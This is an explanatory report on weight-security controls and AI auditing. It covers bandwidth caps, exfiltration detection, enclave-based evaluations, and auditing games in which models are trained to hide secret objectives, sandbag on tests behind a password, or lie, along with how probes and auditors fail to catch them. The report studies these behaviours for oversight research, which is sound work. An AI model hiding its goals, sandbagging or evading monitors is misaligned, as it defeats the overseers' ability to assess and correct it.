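These results probably overstate what ten bits can convey. On the easier tests, Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions, and in the main experiment Opus was given the correct answer. The tests also covered only mathematics, science and programming. In principle, an interpretability tool could work in a similar way. A researcher might ask whether a probe for deception responds to a particular prompt and get back a single bit. This would suit a researcher who already knows what to ask, but it would be a poor way to explore.

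### Anthropic's published controls

Anthropic already limits the bandwidth out of the systems that hold its model weights. It called these limits "preliminary" in its report on the measures for ASL-3, the third level of its own safety scale, under which it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic gave no figure, but expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an intruder deep in its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected.

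Anthropic said its work on bandwidth limits had already been useful, because setting them forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and how. It also described the limits as a step towards an air gap, which it might eventually need. In a shorter announcement, it presented most of its other controls as established practice elsewhere and the bandwidth limits as more specific to protecting weights.

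Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Some code changes need additional reviews, and Claude helps review the routine ones. This is one of the few published accounts of how a developer tries to keep its own security rules from slowing its engineers down. These measures are less strict than those in the SL5 draft, which would also ban interactive coding for people already authorized to work on the weights.

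ASL-3 is not meant to stop state attackers who target Anthropic specifically, or "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Many in-house interpretability researchers would presumably be in the second group. The two-person rule makes theft harder for them, but in 2025 Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop them.

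### A working day under the rules

Interpretability researchers often change their code between experiments, commonly in the kind of interactive notebook that the SL5 draft bans from weight enclaves. Suppose a researcher normally runs 20 versions of an experiment in a day, each depending on the result of the last. If testing, review and signing take an hour per version, the same work takes at least two and a half working days. If they take a day per version, it takes at least four working weeks.

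Researchers could avoid some of this delay by debugging a program on a smaller model and submitting only the finished version. The draft allows less sensitive models outside the weight enclaves, where staff can run code that has not passed full review. This works badly if the smaller model lacks the behaviour under study. A single signed program could also run 20 variations at once. This would suit a planned comparison, but the researcher could not immediately follow up an unexpected result.

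These restrictions would probably affect interpretability researchers more than most of their colleagues. A training run can use one reviewed program for weeks, and experiments that don't involve the protected weights can run outside the weight enclaves. Interpretability researchers often need both the protected weights and new code that has to be reviewed. New test data would also slow them down, because outside material has to wait in a separate area until it passes screening for content designed to attack AI models.

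Fewer people could do the work, because only staff in the top vetting tier may enter the protected rooms without an escort. The company would check these staff again every 13 months and restrict what they do after they leave. Everyone else needs an escort from that tier, who could otherwise be doing research. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can screen people well enough without the government's help.

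In the 2025 talk on data-centre security, Thiergart warned that the strict compartments typical of secret US programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She also doubted that companies could get their engineers to move to data centres in the desert. The draft she later co-wrote partly addresses relocation by allowing the protected network to extend to remote offices, for instance in San Francisco. Researchers there could presumably send signed code to a distant weight enclave and get summaries back, but they would still work in a guarded room without internet access.

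Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a security measure would be "simply untenable" for a company in a competitive market if it slowed research by, say, 50 per cent, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a rival. This is an informed opinion about what companies would accept. No developer seems to have published a comparison of its interpretability work before and after tightening security, so the actual effect on that work is unknown.

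Most researchers outside the companies have no access to the internals of the leading models. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) complain in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that American AI developers block the access that interpretability requires. They point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system for running such research remotely, as a secure way to provide it. Submitting a program for review and receiving a summary would give in-house researchers less access than they have now, but it would give outsiders much more. A company that already reviews its own staff's experiments this way could handle an outsider's program with less extra work.

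### What permitted outputs reveal

A cap limits how much data leaves, whatever its content, so it does little to protect small secrets. Under the example cap, a 32-byte encryption key could leave in about three milliseconds, and a few lines of code that explain an important training method could leave in less than a second. The SL5 draft also lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could use them to train its own model.

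A model's outputs can reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered part of commercial models through the interfaces that ordinary customers use. Brown and colleagues describe the recovered part as the exact final layer, which would hold a little over 1 per cent of the weights in a 70-billion-weight model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the extraction harder.

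Charnock and colleagues cite this work when they warn that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal its size and architecture. But auditors can use these probabilities to estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer, which they can't do if the company withholds them from everyone. The company could instead give the probabilities only to approved auditors, or calculate the estimate inside the protected system and release only that number.

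More recent research considers an intruder who controls the server running a model and hides data in its responses. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose having a second, trusted server recompute the responses and check for differences. In their tests on a 30-billion-weight model, this slowed a hidden leak more than 200-fold. For a one-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of responses a day, they estimate the time needed to leak the weights would rise from about one day to more than 200. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that some kinds of traffic could reduce the slowdown to between 60- and 118-fold.

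Even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different outputs from the same input, because small rounding differences can change which token a model picks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one difference in 41 to 87 per cent of harmless responses, depending on the model. The 2025 paper classified individual tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous but did not specify how to combine these judgements over time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an alarm that triggers at the first dangerous token. It went off on nearly all the harmless traffic and entirely missed one type of simulated leak.

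Their own alarm combines weak evidence from many responses. It caught that type of leak after a median of 6 to 14 responses, with no false alarms in the tests. It did not catch some slower leaks by a better-informed attacker within 250 responses. The researchers conclude that such a leak may be too slow to steal a whole model but could still carry small secrets.

Checks like these detect when a server departs from its approved program, but they do not help if the program itself reveals too much. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) state that their method offers no defence when revealing the weights is part of a model's intended behaviour. Interpretability code would have the same problem. If reviewers approved a program that sends out gradients, a second server would compute the same gradients and detect no discrepancy, though the bandwidth cap would still limit the damage.

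## Experiments on how much inside access helps an auditor

Signed programs, supervised rooms and output caps are burdensome ways to let people study a model's internals, so it matters how much this access helps an auditor. Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument that auditors need it. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but can't rule failures out, because no one can try every input. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault. With inside access, an auditor can search for failures using gradients, look for particular concepts in the activations, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training had only hidden.

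Casper and colleagues draw on a survey of other people's research, which gives stronger evidence for image models than for language models. On image models, searches that use gradients find harmful inputs far more effectively than searches that don't. Gradients are harder to use on text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly, and Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. But they argue that gradient searches find different failures, such as strings of gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used text found by gradient searches on models with public weights. An auditor can therefore sometimes benefit from gradients without access to the protected weights.

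Since 2025, several groups have tested whether inside access helps an auditor by planting a flaw in a model and seeing which tools help the auditor find it.

### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a secret objective and challenged four teams to work out what it was. The objective was to exploit quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave the model documents describing 52 supposed quirks, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit them and to hide that it was doing so.

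*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could use the model only through an ordinary interface. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also mentions the difference in data. The training data included the documents about the quirks, so a team could find the answer by searching text. The game therefore can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that worked in this game did so by helping the auditor trace the model's odd behaviour back to its training data.

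Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. One black-box method had got the original model to reveal something about its quirks in 11.4 per cent of samples, but it got almost nothing from the copy. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more recognisable components. One component became active whenever the copy exploited a quirk, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. In the unmodified Llama 3.3, the same component responds mainly to technical and scientific text. They didn't run a new auditing game, so they aren't sure that finding the component would have helped a team.

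Anthropic repeated the search in May 2026 without the training data, using an AI agent as the auditor and a new tool called a natural language autoencoder. In this tool, one copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A closer reconstruction means that the description captured more of the activation. The agent found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with this tool and in less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

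This is better evidence for inside access than the original game, because nobody could look up the answer. The auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The tool can also invent details, so researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions. The tool reads only activations, but both of its parts start as copies of the model under study, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A developer with locked weights would have to train those copies inside the protected zone and guard them like the original.

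### When better prompting does as well

*AuditBench* covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, including flattery, a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests and a bias against AI regulation. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to train the model against confessing it, and the combinations gave 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

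With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best addition was a black-box tool that raised this to 58 per cent. In this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued each one as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Two similar tools also raised the success rate above 50 per cent. These methods don't use the model's internals, but they require control over the format of the input or the start of the answer, which a customer's chat window doesn't provide.

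Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on those trained more strongly against confessing. Steering the models towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3 per cent overall, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

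Inside access made a large difference in some cases. With one version of the bias against regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a model trained to answer questions about activations. It succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The agent often failed to use good evidence. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests, which was closely related to a planted habit of faking test results, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use such evidence better, so the results partly measure the skill of a small 2025 model.

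Tools that rely on inside access may also appear to help only because they prompt the auditor to ask better questions, which an auditor without them could have asked too. *Pando* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to rule this out. It controls whether each model explains its behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and compares methods on the same set of questions and answers. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. An auditor who suspects concealment can't count on truthful explanations, so this result applies best to models that aren't concealing anything.

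### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power separately in three different tasks, whereas most auditing games give one side more access and record who wins. They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the activations of hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer closest to the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times.

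They measured success in two of the tasks by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a lie with an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

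A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch 95 per cent of lies while also flagging 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each lie it caught.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Gain from inside access | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes |
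| Detecting swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69, averaged over all settings | Little beyond 100 queries |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24–72 billion weights | 100–3,000 replies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model gives men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.45, the gap is 0.15. Inside access adds little here because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who wants a better estimate mainly needs more outputs. A larger probe also cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10.

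In the second task, a dishonest developer runs the model on a different input and reports the result as the answer to the auditor's query. The researchers chose a substitute input that was close to the real one but produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. When the probe saw only the answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data it had. The score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added another 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. The layer closest to the input probably helps because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard.

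An average of 0.69 is far from reliable, although it includes the smallest probes and some tests with a single query per model. Zero-knowledge proofs defend against this fraud more directly, but they are slow, and many developers may find it easier to share a layer of activations.

### Lies the probe had not seen

The third task used the existing language models Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each was asked whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

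Giving the probe one hidden layer improved results more than giving it 30 times as many replies. The average AUROC was 0.92 with 100 replies and the hidden layer closest to the output, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layer. It reached 0.98 with 3,000 replies and one layer, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08. Mistral also departed from the general pattern, because deeper layers kept helping and extra data could make up for missing layers. A regulator who set an access rule after testing one model could misjudge how much access auditors need for another.

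With full access and the most training data, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, the user revealed a harmful intention and the model deliberately gave a different answer from its usual one. The AUROC there was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing, and probes given only text and a summary of the probabilities did slightly better than those also given hidden layers. More training data often made results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned to detect traces of an instruction to lie, which are absent from other kinds of lie.

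This is a serious problem for real audits because an auditor seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to look for. A developer that provides activations for a lie detector should also provide varied examples of the model lying, or the extra access may help very little.

### Activations without the weights file

The highest level of access in these three tasks was to activations, so the probes worked without the audited model's weights. Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data to future work. A program with permission to run a locked model can compute the same activations without anyone reading the weights.

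The amount of data can be small. In the lie-detection task, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, one layer takes 512 bytes per reply, or about 1.5 megabytes for 3,000 replies. Under the example cap of 10 kilobytes per second, that data could leave a weight enclave in about two and a half minutes.

Because one layer was nearly enough for three of the four language models, reviewers might approve a program that records only a single layer. This would release less information about the weights than a tool that exports everything. The auditor would still first need to try several layers to learn which one to ask for, and the choice can matter, as it did for Mistral.

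Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain, with a company that refuses inside access offering more queries or computing power instead. Judging by their results, this would be a reasonable trade in a fairness audit but a poor one in an audit for swapped answers, where no number of plain yes-or-no answers helped.

### A test of deliberate underperformance

The strongest case for giving auditors more than activations comes from a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test and so could pass as harmless when it isn't. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a secret password. The other group had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

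For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes on activations, but they could not use gradients or fine-tune. They judged only one model correctly. They rated all three honest models as very likely to be sandbagging and wrote that the only model fit for release was Cedar, which was a sandbagger. Cedar had 70 billion weights, and its makers had trained it to imitate the real mistakes of an 8-billion-weight model, so its errors looked natural.

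Probes trained to detect deception from activations gave a useful warning about one model, Cedar, whose scores were clearly raised across many tests. But two other models, one honest and one a sandbagger, also set off the probes by using double negatives, a habit the opposing group had planted as a distraction. The auditors could see what was raising these scores but had no good way to correct for it, so they gave the probes little weight. They would have done somewhat better if they had trusted the probes more.

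The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to fine-tune. For each test, they trained the model on one correct worked answer from Claude Opus 4 and measured how much its score improved. Cedar's score rose sharply, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. They ended with two correct judgements out of five. The remaining errors were partly due to lack of time. The second sandbagger, Oak, hid its ability only on a set of hacking challenges, and the auditors never trained it on one. When the researchers trained it on one after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

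Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Training on one worked answer restored the hidden ability of both sandbaggers on the task concerned, but it also raised the scores of some honest models. One honest model gained ten points on a set of hard science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it. This matters less to an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training is the useful figure. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before relying on a test result. They also warn that a model that sandbags to protect its own goal might resist the training, which their password-locked models were not built to do.

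### Fine-tuning and gradients on locked weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but nobody has to read them. An approved program could copy the model inside the protected zone, train the copy on the auditor's example, run the test and delete the copy. Casper and colleagues point to a service that let OpenAI's customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 remotely, so the basic arrangement has existed for years. Fine-tuning requires more from the developer than recording activations does, because the program needs permission to alter weights and each experiment takes computing power and storage. The developer would also have to guard every altered copy until the program deleted it, since the copy might have lost its trained refusals.

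Fewer experiments have tested gradients as an audit tool. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a game in which auditors had to tell a compromised model from a nearly identical clean one. Auditors who had hints about the flaw picked the right model every time using methods based on adversarial attacks, which commonly use gradients. Comparing the two models' internals and tracing which parts of the input mattered gave more mixed results. The experiments used small image models, the kind on which gradients have worked best.

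Tlaie and Farrell list other uses for gradients, such as finding hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour, or checking whether a person's race or sex strongly influences a decision. Many of these don't require the gradients to leave the building. A program could use the gradients to search for a harmful input and return only the input it found, which might be a few hundred bytes long. Reviewers would still have to make sure the program didn't hide anything in that text.

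Comparing the weights of two models is the hardest method to allow when the weights are locked away, and the game run by Taylor and colleagues shows how much it might help. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the 8-billion-weight model that the auditors already had as a trusted reference, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors never recognised it and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95 per cent. They had both sets of weights, but the rules forbade them to work out where a model had come from. A program that compared the two files would probably have found the match almost at once, and it could have reported only a yes or no.

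Comparing activations may serve some of the same purposes. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, used an AI agent to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This comparison requires the developer to keep the earlier version and let the auditor run both.

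Another method adds random noise to the weights, which can sometimes raise a model's score by disrupting whatever makes it underperform. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after their game, the best noisy version scored on average 9 per cent higher than the original on tasks where the model was sandbagging, and 4 per cent higher on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

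None of these results required anyone to read the weights as numbers. But the researchers mostly worked on open models whose weights they held, and they could rewrite their programs whenever an idea failed. Their experiments do not measure how well they would have done if each new program had needed review and a signature.

### Planted flaws and real ones

Almost all these experiments use planted flaws, because researchers need to know the right answer to score the auditor. A planted flaw may be unusually easy to find because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. It may also be unusually hard to find, as when Taylor and colleagues had a team of experts build models to fool the auditors. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger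 for a frontier model.

The way researchers plant a flaw also affects which tools find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how easy models with planted flaws are to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested three white-box methods on medical models with planted biases. All three helped an auditing agent find racial biases, but steering made the agent worse at finding age biases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

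Another limitation is the size of the models tested. The classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks take five numbers as input and have fewer than a thousand weights each. The language models in most of the other experiments have about 70 billion weights, while the largest public models have more than a trillion. A result such as "one layer is nearly enough" might not hold at that scale.

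Auditors of real models also don't know whether there is anything to find. In *AuditBench*, every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make ten guesses. A real auditor would not be very useful if nine of its ten accusations were false. Taylor and colleagues came closer to real conditions by including honest models, and most of their auditors' mistakes were false accusations.

Anthropic has also used its natural language autoencoders on models with no planted flaw. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in 16 per cent of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations. An auditor who read only the outputs would have missed these signs, which bear on whether the tests can be trusted.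 The figures are hard to check because nobody can directly observe what a model suspects. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the tests to look more realistic, the signs of suspicion became less frequent, which gives the figures some support.

They also describe a fault that they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They needed the training data to confirm the cause.

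## Trials of audits and interpretability tools inside enclaves

In most of those experiments, the researchers held the weights of the models they studied. An auditor of a locked model would have to send a program to where the weights are and get back only the program's results. Since 2024, several groups have tried this with processor enclaves.

### GPT-2 and five rows of biology data

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test questions, and the aim was to hide each from the other side. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Claude, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the secret questions a government might ask about topics such as bioweapons.

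The trial used PySyft, OpenMined's software for running code on someone else's data. Each organisation put its real asset on its own server, next to a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules about what it could read and release. Staff at both organisations reviewed and signed the code. Attestation services from Microsoft and Nvidia verified the enclave, an AMD SEV-SNP machine with an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave then received the real model and questions over encrypted connections, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

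The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, so people spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on a simple test of a public model. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of less than two hours for running the evaluation.

OpenMined had already used a simpler version of the procedure in 2023 with Dailymotion, a French video platform. Outside researchers wrote code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on its real records. The researchers found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately promote suggestive videos. According to Beers and Toner, the enclave also let the evaluator choose the model's inputs and keep them secret from the model's owner.

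The researcher in the 2024 trial could not see GPT-2's activations but could see its full architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. This was harmless because the assets were public. A developer would want to hide the architecture of a commercial model, and Trask and colleagues list this as work still to do. The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation, but not whether either would trust an enclave with something valuable.

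### A result that customers can check

Customers of an audited model usually can't tell whether the model answering them is the one that passed the audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for them to check. The developer loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing hashes of the model and the test, along with one overall score. This record goes into a public log. Later, the developer runs its commercial service in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. A zero-knowledge proof could give customers similar assurance without requiring them to trust a chip maker, but it takes much longer to produce.

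The researchers, from the University of Cambridge, built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which ran the model on a CPU alone. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight to save memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. They compared it with a GPU running the same model at 16 bits per weight.

| | CPU in an enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
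|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on a test of harmful chats | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10 per cent. It more than doubled the price, because it shares a machine with an ordinary operating system and the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get the same number of cores. Most of the remaining cost came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's summary gives the figure as 21.7, which is the ratio between an ordinary CPU and the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave takes four and a half minutes to produce a 500-token answer.

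The audited model was also a compressed copy. The protocol can prove that an enclave made the copy from the developer's original, but not that the two behave alike, and a developer could use the copy's score to sell the original. Schnabl and colleagues expect that even with confidential-computing GPUs, larger models that don't fit on one will need to be compressed. Amazon makes the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud, so all parties have to trust it in both roles. The auditor gets only the overall score.

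### Secret questions for a private model

In 2026, Google DeepMind ran the first such trial on a company's private model. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to Google.

Secret questions are valuable because a model may have met the published ones in training. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of this in 2024 for about half of the 31 models they tested. An evaluator who sends questions to a developer's ordinary interface has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. The November paper on the trial, by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describes a procedure that is meant to replace that promise:

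1. The model's owner publishes a mock interface, which accepts requests in the same format as the real model. The evaluator writes its code and prepares its questions using this interface.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
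4. The owner uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and test code. Either may black out parts of its code.
5. Each party reads the other's code and a signed report on the blacked-out parts, and then approves or refuses.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to the party or parties named in advance. It is then shut down.

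The signed report lets one side approve the other's code without reading all of it. Suppose Google wants to hide how it arranges the calculations in a layer. It can black out those lines, and an OpenMined program called syft-restrict checks that they call only functions on an agreed list. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, because it sends no data anywhere, but not one that opens a network connection. The method assumes that a company's secrets lie in how it combines basic operations, since the operations themselves come from public software such as PyTorch.

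The evaluator's hidden code needs a stricter list of allowed functions, because the evaluator normally receives the results. These functions must be unable to leak the owner's secrets, as well as unable to use the network. This is difficult to guarantee by checking functions one at a time, because of the composition attacks that the SL5 draft warns of.

### Two tests of Gemini

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on outside audits, ran the first test. It used reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

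The Gemini model ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the questions nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. An evaluator can learn much more from the text of answers than from an overall score, but the staff received no activations, token probabilities or other internals.

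Trask and colleagues report that the procedure worked between organisations with something to lose, which the 2024 trial could not show. They do not give Gemini's score or the number of questions. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing cost, but do not say how long either took.

Three of the limits they admit concern how much AVERI had to take on trust. The allow-list works only if a model's hidden code uses nothing but public functions, but Gemini also relies on Google's private ones. Replacing those would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code nor get a complete report on the hidden parts. Google told AVERI about this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

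Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders cannot independently reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process, but each build includes a private signing key, so anyone who compiles the same source without that key gets a different file.

These limits compound each other because Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, from whom AVERI was hiding its questions. In the general design, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the enclave. But Google's employees can physically reach the servers, and researchers have shown that such access can defeat TDX. AVERI's questions were better protected than under an ordinary contract, but their secrecy still depended a good deal on Google's honesty.

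The trial provides less evidence about the security of the weights. They were already on Google's own cloud and stayed there, so the trial showed only that two evaluators could use them without getting a copy. Keeping the weights from Google's staff was not part of the trial. The model was also small enough to fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Trask and colleagues leave clusters of protected machines to future work.

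They speculate that an enclave could one day help test models with advanced hacking skills. If such a model changed its own weights or test environment, they write, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the enclave they describe computes these hashes as it loads each layer of software, so it would not detect a later change unless it measured the software again.

### An AI model as the reviewer

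If human review is the bottleneck, an AI model might take over part of it. In July 2026, researchers released a prototype of an "auditor in a box", which puts a publicly available language model in an enclave between two parties who don't trust each other. The parties first sign a plan listing the inputs, each step and the permitted outputs. A step can be a prompt for the model or ordinary code.

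In the example that comes with the prototype, an AI company may ask only how many of a user's chat messages concern work and how many are personal. The model checks that the plan allows the question, classifies the messages and releases only the totals. A plan can also limit the output to a single bit per run. Ordinary code enforces this limit, so the model cannot release more even if it makes a mistake. An auditor might use this to get a weekly yes-or-no answer on whether a company trains on its model's written reasoning.

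Because the reviewing model is public, either party can practise on its own copy until it finds an input that misleads the model. The designers suggest picking one of several models at random for each run, so that a trick would have to work on all of them. A clean result covers only the data that went into the box, and a company might keep other records elsewhere. The designers therefore suggest having a human auditor return regularly to check that the box is still connected to the company's real systems.

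The prototype is far from ready for that. In the demonstration, anyone can sign in as both parties and read each side's data. The prototype also examines records rather than another model's activations, so it is more relevant to the documents and logs that auditors request than to interpretability.

### Activations from a 744-billion-weight model

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried an interpretability tool in an enclave in 2026. Alejandro Tlaie led the work, which followed up on Tlaie and Farrell's 2025 proposals. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave computing and supplied the platform, so the company had a commercial interest in the outcome.

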